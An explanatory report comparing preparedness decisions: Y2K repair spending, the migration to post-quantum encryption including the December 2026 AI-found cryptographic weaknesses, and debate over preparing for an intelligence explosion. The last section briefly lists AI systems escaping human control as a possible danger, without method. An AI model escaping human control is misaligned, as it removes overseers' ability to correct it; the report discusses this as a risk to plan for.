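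The surveys partly support both sides. The fault was real and widespread, but companies usually dealt with it before customers noticed. This is good evidence that fix on failure works for ordinary office systems, but much weaker evidence that it works for systems that must not stop even briefly.

### Italy, Eastern Europe and small firms

Italy did have failures. The Senate committee listed problems at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and billing errors at Telecom Italia. These were mostly nuisances, as Quiggin would expect. Because Italy had repaired critical systems, its experience supports limited repair but doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs.

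Quiggin himself recommends something close to limited repair. In *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the date change, he again made an exception for critical systems that need exact timing. Below his article, a software engineer described finding faults in laboratory systems of the kind that handled tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Some tests were urgent and the samples could spoil, so a laboratory could not wait for a failure and catch up later.

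Late starters also benefited from other people's work. In 1996, estimates put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the price fell to a few cents as automated tools improved. At five cents a line, repairing a program of 10 million lines would cost $500,000, compared with at least $10 million at the 1996 price. Late preparation cost much less for countries that could copy others, although the rule for choosing between acting now and waiting assumed that it usually costs more because people have to hurry.

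Quiggin doubted this explanation because the official account had stressed the need to check vast numbers of individual devices. But late starters could learn from earlier tests which devices were safe to ignore, and they could install ready-made updates for standard software. He also asked why Australia had not copied Italy and let others pay. That might have worked for one medium-sized country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or tested the equipment.

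Eastern Europe is a weaker comparison, because fewer of its essential services depended on computers. To adjust for such differences, the centre calculated spending relative to the number of automated systems in each of 50 countries. The adjusted figures ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. They should have been similar everywhere if costs had been roughly proportional to dependence on computers, as the centre concluded. Falling repair prices and hidden costs may account for part of the gap, but its size supports Quiggin's view that some countries spent more than they needed to. Some of the saving was only temporary, though, because most repairs outside the United States were clock changes that would have to be replaced with a permanent fix.

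Small firms are the best evidence for fix on failure. GAO reported that by mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders, most of which had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, and a clinic could then correct its software and resubmit, with some extra work and a late payment. But clinics could wait to fix their software partly because Medicare's own critical systems were working.

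### Spending before and during 1999

Quiggin's evidence from the quiet of 1999 came too late to affect what organisations had already spent. By the end of 1998, they had spent about $79 billion, or 70% of the American total, according to International Data Corporation. Stopping all repairs on 1 January 1999 would have saved at most $35 billion. Stopping in the middle of the year would have saved about $20 billion, assuming that spending was even through the year. His claim that most of the money was wasted therefore depends on the earlier spending, which we should judge by what people knew at the time.

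By 1998 programmers knew that the fault existed and when it would cause failures, but not how much damage it would do. Tests at some power plants had found errors that could force a shutdown. Whether to repair a system in advance depended on how the cost of repair compared with the expected cost of waiting. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank's payment system has a 50% chance of failing, failure would cost $100 million and repair costs $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million, so the bank should repair it. A program that prints an office report may be just as likely to fail, but if repairing it in advance costs $50,000 and dealing with a failure costs $20,000, the expected cost of waiting is only $10,000. Waiting can also be cheaper because a failure shows programmers where to look, which saves much of the cost of searching.

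Some early spending could have been avoided using what people knew then. The argument about batteries needed no testing. A modest sample could also have challenged the forecast for embedded chips. If 2% of all chips were faulty, the chance of finding no faults among 300 randomly chosen ones would be about 0.2%. One sample would have shown that the general figure was doubtful, though it would not have settled the matter for every industry, since chips and their uses differ. Instead, official advice at the Australian government body where Quiggin was a board member included checking microwave ovens.

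By November 1999, officials were reassuring people. Brown and Campbell expected at most a brief effect on American growth. John Koskinen, who led the president's Y2K council, said that basic infrastructure was ready although "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). It still made sense to finish testing critical systems. Backup plans and on-call staff were also worth paying for, particularly under fix on failure, which works only if someone is available to make repairs.

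There was much less reason to replace equipment because of its chips or to repair minor programs. Late changes were also risky. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours, and the flow of data stayed low for several days.

Some of the Y2K spending would have been useful even without the bug. Many organisations made their first full inventory of their computer systems, and the Department of Defense learned how many critical systems it had. Such an inventory comes close to a no-regret measure. But Y2K work also took money and programmers away from more productive projects, which reduced the overall benefit.

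The evidence supports repairing critical systems early and fixing most others only after they fail. It does not show how much of the $100 billion spent in the United States went to critical systems. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had served on technical committees for Y2K, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90% of the money was well spent. He was guessing, and his work on Y2K gave him a reason to judge the spending favorably, but even his estimate implies that $10 billion to $20 billion was wasted.

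### Why institutions overspent

Nobody carried out a full cost-benefit review that could have replaced such guesses. The Senate committee had pressed for the effort, and its final report included a section on its own contributions. The international centre likewise described the success of its own network, and GAO looked for management lessons. In Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, Quiggin found only a 17-page official report that did not weigh costs against benefits. He also had an interest, because he had publicly predicted that little would happen.

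Organisations could have reviewed whether their repairs were needed by keeping copies of their unrepaired programs, running them on isolated machines with the date set to 2000 and recording which failures would have stopped a payment or a service. The results would have helped distinguish the preparedness paradox from a false alarm for each system.

Quiggin attributed the overspending mainly to the incentives of people inside organisations. He gave lobbying a smaller role because, although consultants profited from the concern and amplified it, he thought it was already well established by then. A manager who recommended fix on failure might be blamed for any breakdown and would get little credit for the savings, most of which would go to other people. Recommending full repair was safer for the manager, because a quiet New Year would look like success.

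Quiggin thought the threat of lawsuits made this worse. Jurors could easily understand the bug, and a complete repair was possible, so a company that had knowingly left it alone would have had a weak defence. Nobody expected to be sued for repairing too much. He thought this helped to explain why English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, spent so heavily. The international figures fit this explanation poorly. Sweden had the highest adjusted spending, and some analysts cited by the Senate committee believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Managers in these countries could still have feared blame, even if they did not fear lawsuits.

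Brown and Campbell described an opposing pressure to spend too little on repairs. When a bank or an electricity company decides how much to repair, it counts its own losses but may ignore the harm its failure would do to others. Public attention helped to correct this, but it also fell on businesses whose failure would have hurt hardly anyone else.

Quiggin proposed three reforms. Governments should rely less on lawsuits to assign blame for decisions about risk. Where there is strong pressure to agree, they should appoint an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" who once collected evidence against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. They should also evaluate large programs afterwards, especially preventive ones. Quiggin doubted that these reforms would have stopped the overspending, but he thought they might have reduced it and moved some of the money into general disaster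 planning.

An official sceptic would probably have helped most in 1997, when most of the money was still unspent, by asking which systems needed repair in advance. Even in late 1998, a sceptic could have asked for the evidence behind the chip forecasts. Limiting lawsuits is riskier than appointing a sceptic, because the fear of being sued also pushes companies to repair systems that other people depend on. Congress did not pass a law to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits until July 1999, when Americans had already spent about four fifths of the money.

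## Replacing encryption before it can be broken

Organisations are replacing their encryption in case someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the codes that protect most of the internet. Nobody has built one, and some scientists think nobody will. Programmers knew the exact date on which the year 2000 bug would cause failures, but these organisations don't know when, or if, their encryption will be broken this way. The US government began choosing standard replacement codes in 2016, and the United States and Britain want their most important systems to use them by about 2030. The work turned out to be useful against another threat in December 2026, when two AI companies announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption in use.

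### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, lets two people who have never met agree on a key even if others are listening. Each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. A private key can also produce a digital signature, which shows who sent a message or software update and that nobody has altered it.

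When a phone connects to a bank, a signature shows that it has reached the real bank. The two computers then agree on a temporary key (key establishment), which a faster conventional cipher uses to scramble everything else. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi, cars and city power grids among the things that cryptography protects.

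Public-key systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer. The product in RSA usually has 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a practical time.

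In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To take 15 as an example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually share a factor with the number being factored, and an ordinary computer can extract it easily.

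For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold a huge number of these remainders in one combined state. The parts of that state then interfere like waves, so most wrong answers cancel out and a measurement gives information about the pattern's length. A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. Conventional ciphers are much safer, because the best known quantum attack only makes guessing the key faster, and a longer key makes up for that.

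### Why recorded data is already at risk

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it and read it once a machine exists that can decrypt it. This practice is known as "harvest now, decrypt later", according to the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of an explanation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's civilian encryption standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later.

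Fix on failure cannot work here, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that someone else holds. In the rule for choosing between acting now and waiting, q was the chance that the warning comes too late, and it is close to one for secrets that an eavesdropper has already copied. The owner of the first code-breaking machine would also have good reason to keep it secret, so there might be no warning.

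Digital signatures are less urgent to replace than encryption. Attackers can't forge them until they have a quantum computer powerful enough to do it, so an organisation that replaces its signatures shortly before then is mostly safe. Waiting doesn't work for satellites, industrial controllers and other equipment that stays in service for decades and can't accept a new signature method.

### Mosca's rule

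Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration to new encryption takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old code. If the migration starts today, the last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If the code falls before then, an eavesdropper can read that message too early. An organisation should therefore act now if

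x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years, needs eight years to switch to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in fifteen. The hospital is already late, because 10 + 8 is more than 15. A record sent in year 5 is safe because it stops being sensitive in year 15. Records sent between year 5 and year 8 are exposed, the last of them for three years. The table shows how the result changes with the date the encryption is broken.

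| Years until the code falls | Latest safe start | What an eavesdropper could read too early if migration starts now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 years from now | Nothing |
| 20 | 2 years from now | Nothing |
| 18 | Now | Nothing |
| 15 | 3 years ago | Messages from years 5 to 8 |
| 10 | 8 years ago | All messages until migration ends |
| 5 | 13 years ago | All messages until migration ends, and those from the past five years |

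The rule is very sensitive to z, the figure people know least about. It also depends on the kind of data. A card payment, for example, may need almost no lasting secrecy. With x = 0, the same hospital would have seven years to spare if its encryption were broken fifteen years from now.

Mosca's rule shows whether time is short, but not how much an organisation should pay to save time. Suppose the hospital is considering starting its migration two years later and estimates a 20% chance that its encryption will be broken within twenty years. If that happens, the delay exposes up to two more years of messages. At a loss of $15 million for each exposed year, the delay costs up to 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, on average. Waiting would make sense if it saved more than that, for example because migration tools became much cheaper, as repair tools for the year 2000 bug did.

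### How large a machine, and how soon

Engineers measure quantum computers in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many physical qubits to protect each unit of information. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 617-digit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common elliptic-curve key in minutes.

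Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, wrote that no code-breaking quantum computer exists and that one could be years away. But better methods cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA twentyfold in six years. Someone who watches only the hardware could therefore be surprised, since a new paper can suddenly shorten the time left before encryption can be broken.

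Some people doubt that the machine will ever work. The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent quantum computers from running long calculations. His view became harder to defend in December 2024, when Google showed that errors in one unit of stored information roughly halved each time engineers enlarged the group of qubits protecting it. But that experiment only preserved information, whereas breaking a key would take billions of operations.

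Others doubt the date. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published records for quantum factoring with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. They did this to show that experimenters had chosen numbers with easily found factors or simplified the problem beforehand. After two decades of such demonstrations, quantum computers had made almost no progress on factoring that mattered. This is a good reason to ignore new factoring records, but it is weaker evidence about the date. Most of the difficulty lies in building a machine that corrects its own errors. Once that works, factoring larger numbers is mainly a matter of building larger machines, so progress could look flat for years and then come quickly.

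A more practical objection is that an attacker would have to choose targets. A modern web connection usually has its own temporary key, so each recorded connection needs a separate attack. At ten minutes per key, one machine running all year could decrypt about 52,600 connections, a tiny share of the world's traffic. Paoletto also noted that, according to IBM, human error causes most data breaches. A small firm with few long-lived secrets would probably gain more from better passwords and backups than from an early migration. The objection is much weaker for diplomats, intelligence agencies and hospitals, whose records could be valuable enough to justify the machine time.

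### Standards, deadlines and costs

NIST began a public competition for new algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to find the grid point closest to a given position in so many dimensions, even with a quantum computer.

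The eight years of testing were worthwhile. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of the competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have replaced working encryption with broken encryption. Waiting was useful while candidates were still being eliminated, but much less so once the standards were final.

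The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set dates for the government's most valuable and sensitive civilian systems. The rest have until 2035, according to Matishak and Martin. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gave the dates for national security purchases and for Google. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported the British timetable from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

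| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| US federal contractors, under a rule still to be proposed in June 2026 | Compliance with NIST standards | End of 2030 |
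| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

These dates do not mean that officials expect a code-breaking machine in 2030. An agency that switches key establishment on the last permitted day will have used the old encryption until the end of 2030. If its messages must stay secret for ten years, the deadline fully protects them only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040. The extra year for signatures also makes sense, because attackers can record encrypted messages now to decrypt later, but they can't forge signatures until a code-breaking machine exists.

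In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate was rough and excluded national security systems and the private sector. Federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion on the year 2000 bug, which is more than twice the encryption estimate after adjusting for inflation.

Much of the change is cheap because it arrives through ordinary software updates. Martin reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The expensive part is replacing old equipment that nobody can update. A power company that plans to replace its controllers in 2028 can buy models that support the new standards. If it buys the old kind, it may have to replace them again a few years later, a cost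 the NSA warned about.

The US government is promoting quantum computing rather than slowing it to reduce the danger. Willrich (2026) described a second executive order, signed the same day as the first, that promotes American work on the technology. The government can do this because new encryption removes much of the danger while preserving the technology's other uses.

### The announcements of December 2026

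By mid-2026, AI had become good at finding flaws in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used conventional cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The attack was not practical, but Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of both standards, Otto reported.

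On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of separate findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch.

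Many people confused the two findings because they came within days of each other. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Whitehouse said the same day that the other discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses that had always existed. The new US standards rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They also brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

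The secrecy contributed to alarm. Johnson described growing speculation online that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Soghoian called panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades" and argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Publishing the affected algorithms would help defenders decide what to replace first but would also show attackers where to look.

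Soghoian also cited a Reuters report that the NSA had halted AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. He thought such restrictions unwise and unlikely to work. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that other laboratories would make similar discoveries anyway. They have a commercial interest in continuing, but their argument is reasonable, since a halt in the United States does not remove a weakness that researchers elsewhere can find. A halt could still allow some more time for the migration.

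### When a preparation works against a different threat

The people who designed post-quantum encryption were mainly worried about quantum computers. In December 2026, their encryption became the recommended protection against weaknesses that researchers had found with AI. This is a point in favour of the preparation, but it gives no new reason to expect a quantum computer by 2040.

The original case for migrating may still have been too narrow. The case for a measure should count all the threats it protects against. Suppose migration costs 10 and prevents a loss of 400, and any warning would come too late. With a 2% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer, the expected loss is 8, so migrating isn't worth it. If there is also an independent 2% chance that someone finds a mathematical shortcut for breaking the encryption, the chance of at least one of the two is just under 4%, which raises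 the expected loss to about 15.8 and makes migrating worth it.

Protection against classical attacks was part of the plan beforehand, at least in general terms. This matters because people can find an unexpected benefit in almost any spending once they look for one. The June order defined post-quantum cryptography as resistant to attack by both quantum and classical computers, and NIST had asked for both kinds of security when it opened its competition. Cryptographers also knew that nobody had proved the old problems to be hard.

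The timing was also partly lucky. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). If NIST had opened its competition in 2026 and taken just as long, the NSA would have had no finished standards to recommend until 2034.

Green made an exception for the possibility that AI will undermine all the hard problems on which encryption rests. If Anthropic's lattice paper had reported a practical attack on ML-KEM, organisations that had migrated early would have been worse off than those that waited. One safeguard is to combine an old and a new method, as major web browsers already do, so that an attacker has to break both. Another is to have a replacement ready that uses different mathematics. In 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that does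 not depend on lattices.

The most general preparation is the ability to quickly replace any algorithm that fails. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, recommends building this ability into the migration. An organisation needs a list of every place where it uses encryption, and software that lets engineers change the method without rebuilding the whole system. The list is needed even if quantum computers never work, so making it is close to a no-regret measure.

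It is too early to say how large the benefit was. Nobody has reported an attack that the new encryption stopped, and Johnson noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses only reduce the old algorithms' security or break them completely. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green pointed out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way.

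### The cost of haste

Changing important systems quickly has its own risks, and several failures in November 2026 drew attention to them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. Microsoft's outage on 11 November interrupted email and other office software worldwide, and a network fault at the aviation agency grounded flights nationwide for hours.

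Officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. The connection with AI is indirect. AI tools are finding many security flaws, organisations are hurrying to install fixes before attackers can exploit those flaws, and a hurried fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

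None of this was part of the post-quantum migration, but the outage attributed to a patch shows that even an agency with great technical skill can disrupt its own network while trying to protect it. The faulty year 2000 repair that interrupted the Pentagon's satellite intelligence was a similar mistake. These two cases can't show how often such fixes do harm.

How quickly a company should install a security fix depends on how soon an attacker could use the flaw. Suppose that installing the fix tonight, without testing, carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost $10 million. Two weeks of testing would lower that chance to 0.5%, saving $150,000 on average, but would leave the flaw open. If there is a 1% chance of an attack in those two weeks, and an attack would cost $50 million, waiting costs $500,000 on average and the company should install the fix tonight. If the chance of an attack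 is only 0.1%, waiting costs $50,000 on average and the company should test first.

Most of the post-quantum migration resembles the second case. Two weeks of testing would lengthen an eight-year project by about half a percent, while a faulty change to a payment system could stop payments immediately. Starting early leaves time for careful testing. Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans.

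The British response in December was consistent with this. The NCSC kept its 2030 date, and Whitehouse said that the deadlines "aren't optional" and that organisations could no longer excuse delay by saying quantum computers may never arrive. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others. Anthropic and OpenAI can try to finish in a few months because they have many skilled engineers and fairly new systems. If a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment tried to match them, it would risk interrupting treatment to protect records that an eavesdropper may never have copied.

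## The argument for preparing for an intelligence explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse want governments to prepare for a threat much broader and less certain than the one to encryption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, forcing people to make many important decisions too quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think drastic measures against a sudden change could do harm. The two pairs still recommend many of the same preparations.

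### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. In March 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that better software let the same computing power do ten times as much work each year. Together these give 25-fold growth a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate.

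Such growth hardly matters while AI does very little research. Suppose AI contributes 0.1% as much research as people do. If its contribution grows 25-fold each year, it will contribute 2.5% as much as people after one year, about 60% as much after two and roughly 15 times as much after three. Someone who watched only the total amount of research would notice little change in the first year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse used a standard economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns to work out how much research effort a century of progress needs. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones are harder, and people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. They estimate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the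 next hundred years will add up to about 1,240 times this year's effort, while doubling it every year would add up to about 1,020 times in only ten years.

In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop developers from training larger models just when AI matches human researchers, and other improvements slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They also raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, because the need for experiments and laboratory equipment would slow research. Even then, the projected growth is a thousand times the required increase.

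### The assumptions that matter most

The margin is so large that the exact growth rates matter little. Duplication of work doesn't change the result much either. If doubling the number of researchers raised their output by only about 40%, the simpler calculation would require growth by a factor of roughly 50,000, still far below ten million.

The result also doesn't depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software and the better AI then improves it further. Such a loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even, but their conservative scenario leaves the loop out.

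The argument depends on AI that can do almost all the thinking involved in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possibly much sooner. They pointed out that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, but acknowledged that test tasks are tidier than real research, where people must choose a direction and may wait days for a result.

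Extra thinking must also be able to make up for shortages of other things. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 20% of the time needed for a discovery and can't be shortened. Even if the thinking took no time, research would be only five times faster, however many AI researchers were added. A century of progress in a decade requires research to be ten times faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually build robots to run more of them. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because ten years of rapid advances in mathematics and software might count as a century of progress on average without producing the weapons and factories behind many of the dangers they describe.

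### Grand challenges

To show how speed alone could cause harm, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster while people think at their normal speed, as if they had lived through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have made a quite different and much riskier decision.

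MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would strongly affect how well the future goes. One is that AI systems might escape human control. Another is new weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of insect-sized drones. A ruler with an automated army might no longer need the loyalty of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders today. Governments would have to decide whether AI systems have rights and who owns resources in space. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods, or help people check claims better than ever. Some challenges are opportunities, such as sharing out enormous new wealth.

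A long list of dangers can make a case look stronger than it is. Almost every danger on this list depends on the same event, an intelligence explosion, so most of them become less urgent if progress stays slow. In the rule for choosing between acting now and waiting, a longer list raises L, the possible loss, but not p, the probability of the shock.

### Whether later AI could solve these problems

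An obvious objection is that preparing for anything except AI safety would be a waste of time, because an intelligence explosion would also produce extremely capable AI. If that AI is dangerous, the other challenges hardly matter, and if it is safe, people can ask it to help with them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later. But some dangers could arrive before AI that can handle them. For example, a politician or the head of an AI company might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and the more capable AI that came later would work for that person.

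Other measures have long lead times that better AI may not shorten. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and elected leaders usually serve terms of several years. If an intelligence explosion began next year, most of today's leaders would still be in office, however good the available advice was.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a race for resources worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. They could agree in advance that the winner will give the loser 20. Each country would still expect 50 on average, but would get at least 20 even if it lost, so two cautious governments would sign. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to offer such a deal.

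The winner might also be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. An agreement is more likely to last if it changes who holds power beforehand. Their proposal to keep data centres and chip production spread across several democratic countries would do this, because no single government could then easily take control of all of them.

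### What they would do now

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of this preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed". The table shows whether their main proposals meet the stricter no-regret standard.

| Proposal | Value without an intelligence explosion | No-regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Give civil servants secure access to the best AI systems and train them to use them | Faster and better public services | Yes, if the systems are reliable enough |
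| Stockpile protective equipment and watch for new diseases | Protection in ordinary pandemics | Yes, up to a point |
| Build AI tools that check claims and forecast events | Better everyday decisions | Probably |
| Decide in advance how AI should respond to, say, an unconstitutional order from a president | Less misuse of existing AI | Probably |
| Agree on rules for resources in space | Clearer law for mining companies, but little use for rules about other stars | Partly |
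| Keep chip production and data centres spread across democracies | More secure supplies, possibly at higher prices | Depends on the cost |
| Require safety tests before companies release powerful AI | Fewer dangerous products, but later benefits | Depends on the rules |
| Study which rights AI systems should have | Little, unless existing systems already have interests that matter | No, but it is cheap |

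They also suggest fixing a trigger in advance to mark the start of the explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. In the earlier example, however, AI's contribution rose from 2.5% to about 60% of the human total in one year. At that pace, a 50% trigger might leave time for an emergency order but not for a treaty, so slower measures need a lower trigger.

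The most surprising suggestion is to speed up progress in AI software now. Early progress would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the fastest phase might be less extreme. This precaution is risky because it could bring the danger closer and nobody could undo it. It makes sense only for someone already confident that an intelligence explosion is coming.

### AI as normal technology

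Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps, each of which takes time. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it.

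Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such problems to keep AI out of many important decisions until people have tested it thoroughly.

They conclude that even a sudden improvement in AI methods would not suddenly transform the economy. They also doubt that such a jump will happen, and expect AI to take over more of AI research gradually. In September 2025 they added a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology. In it, they warned that readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. It is mainly about adoption, so the quality of one model doesn't prove or disprove it.

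A better test is how quickly people start to use AI for important work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, although probably fewer than 10% of people did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the number of users can exaggerate the effect on work. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is from August 2024, so it is too old to show how much people use AI at work in 2026.

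Slow adoption is most reassuring about jobs, the subject of a public dispute among economists in July 2026, because AI can't replace workers until employers use it. It is less reassuring about weapons and seizures of power, because a small group could misuse AI without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, which limits what we can conclude from it about several of the grand challenges. They argue that existing defences against biological weapons, such as controls on dangerous materials, also work against attackers who use AI. That is a good reason to strengthen those defences, but the danger could still grow quickly.

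### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause, because they see no sound basis for estimating that probability. They favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. This works well for cheap measures, but before adopting an expensive one, a government still has to judge, if only informally, roughly how likely the danger is.

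They oppose most attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, such as requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they think such limits would require increasingly harsh enforcement. If the limits left only a few companies in business, one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of products at once.

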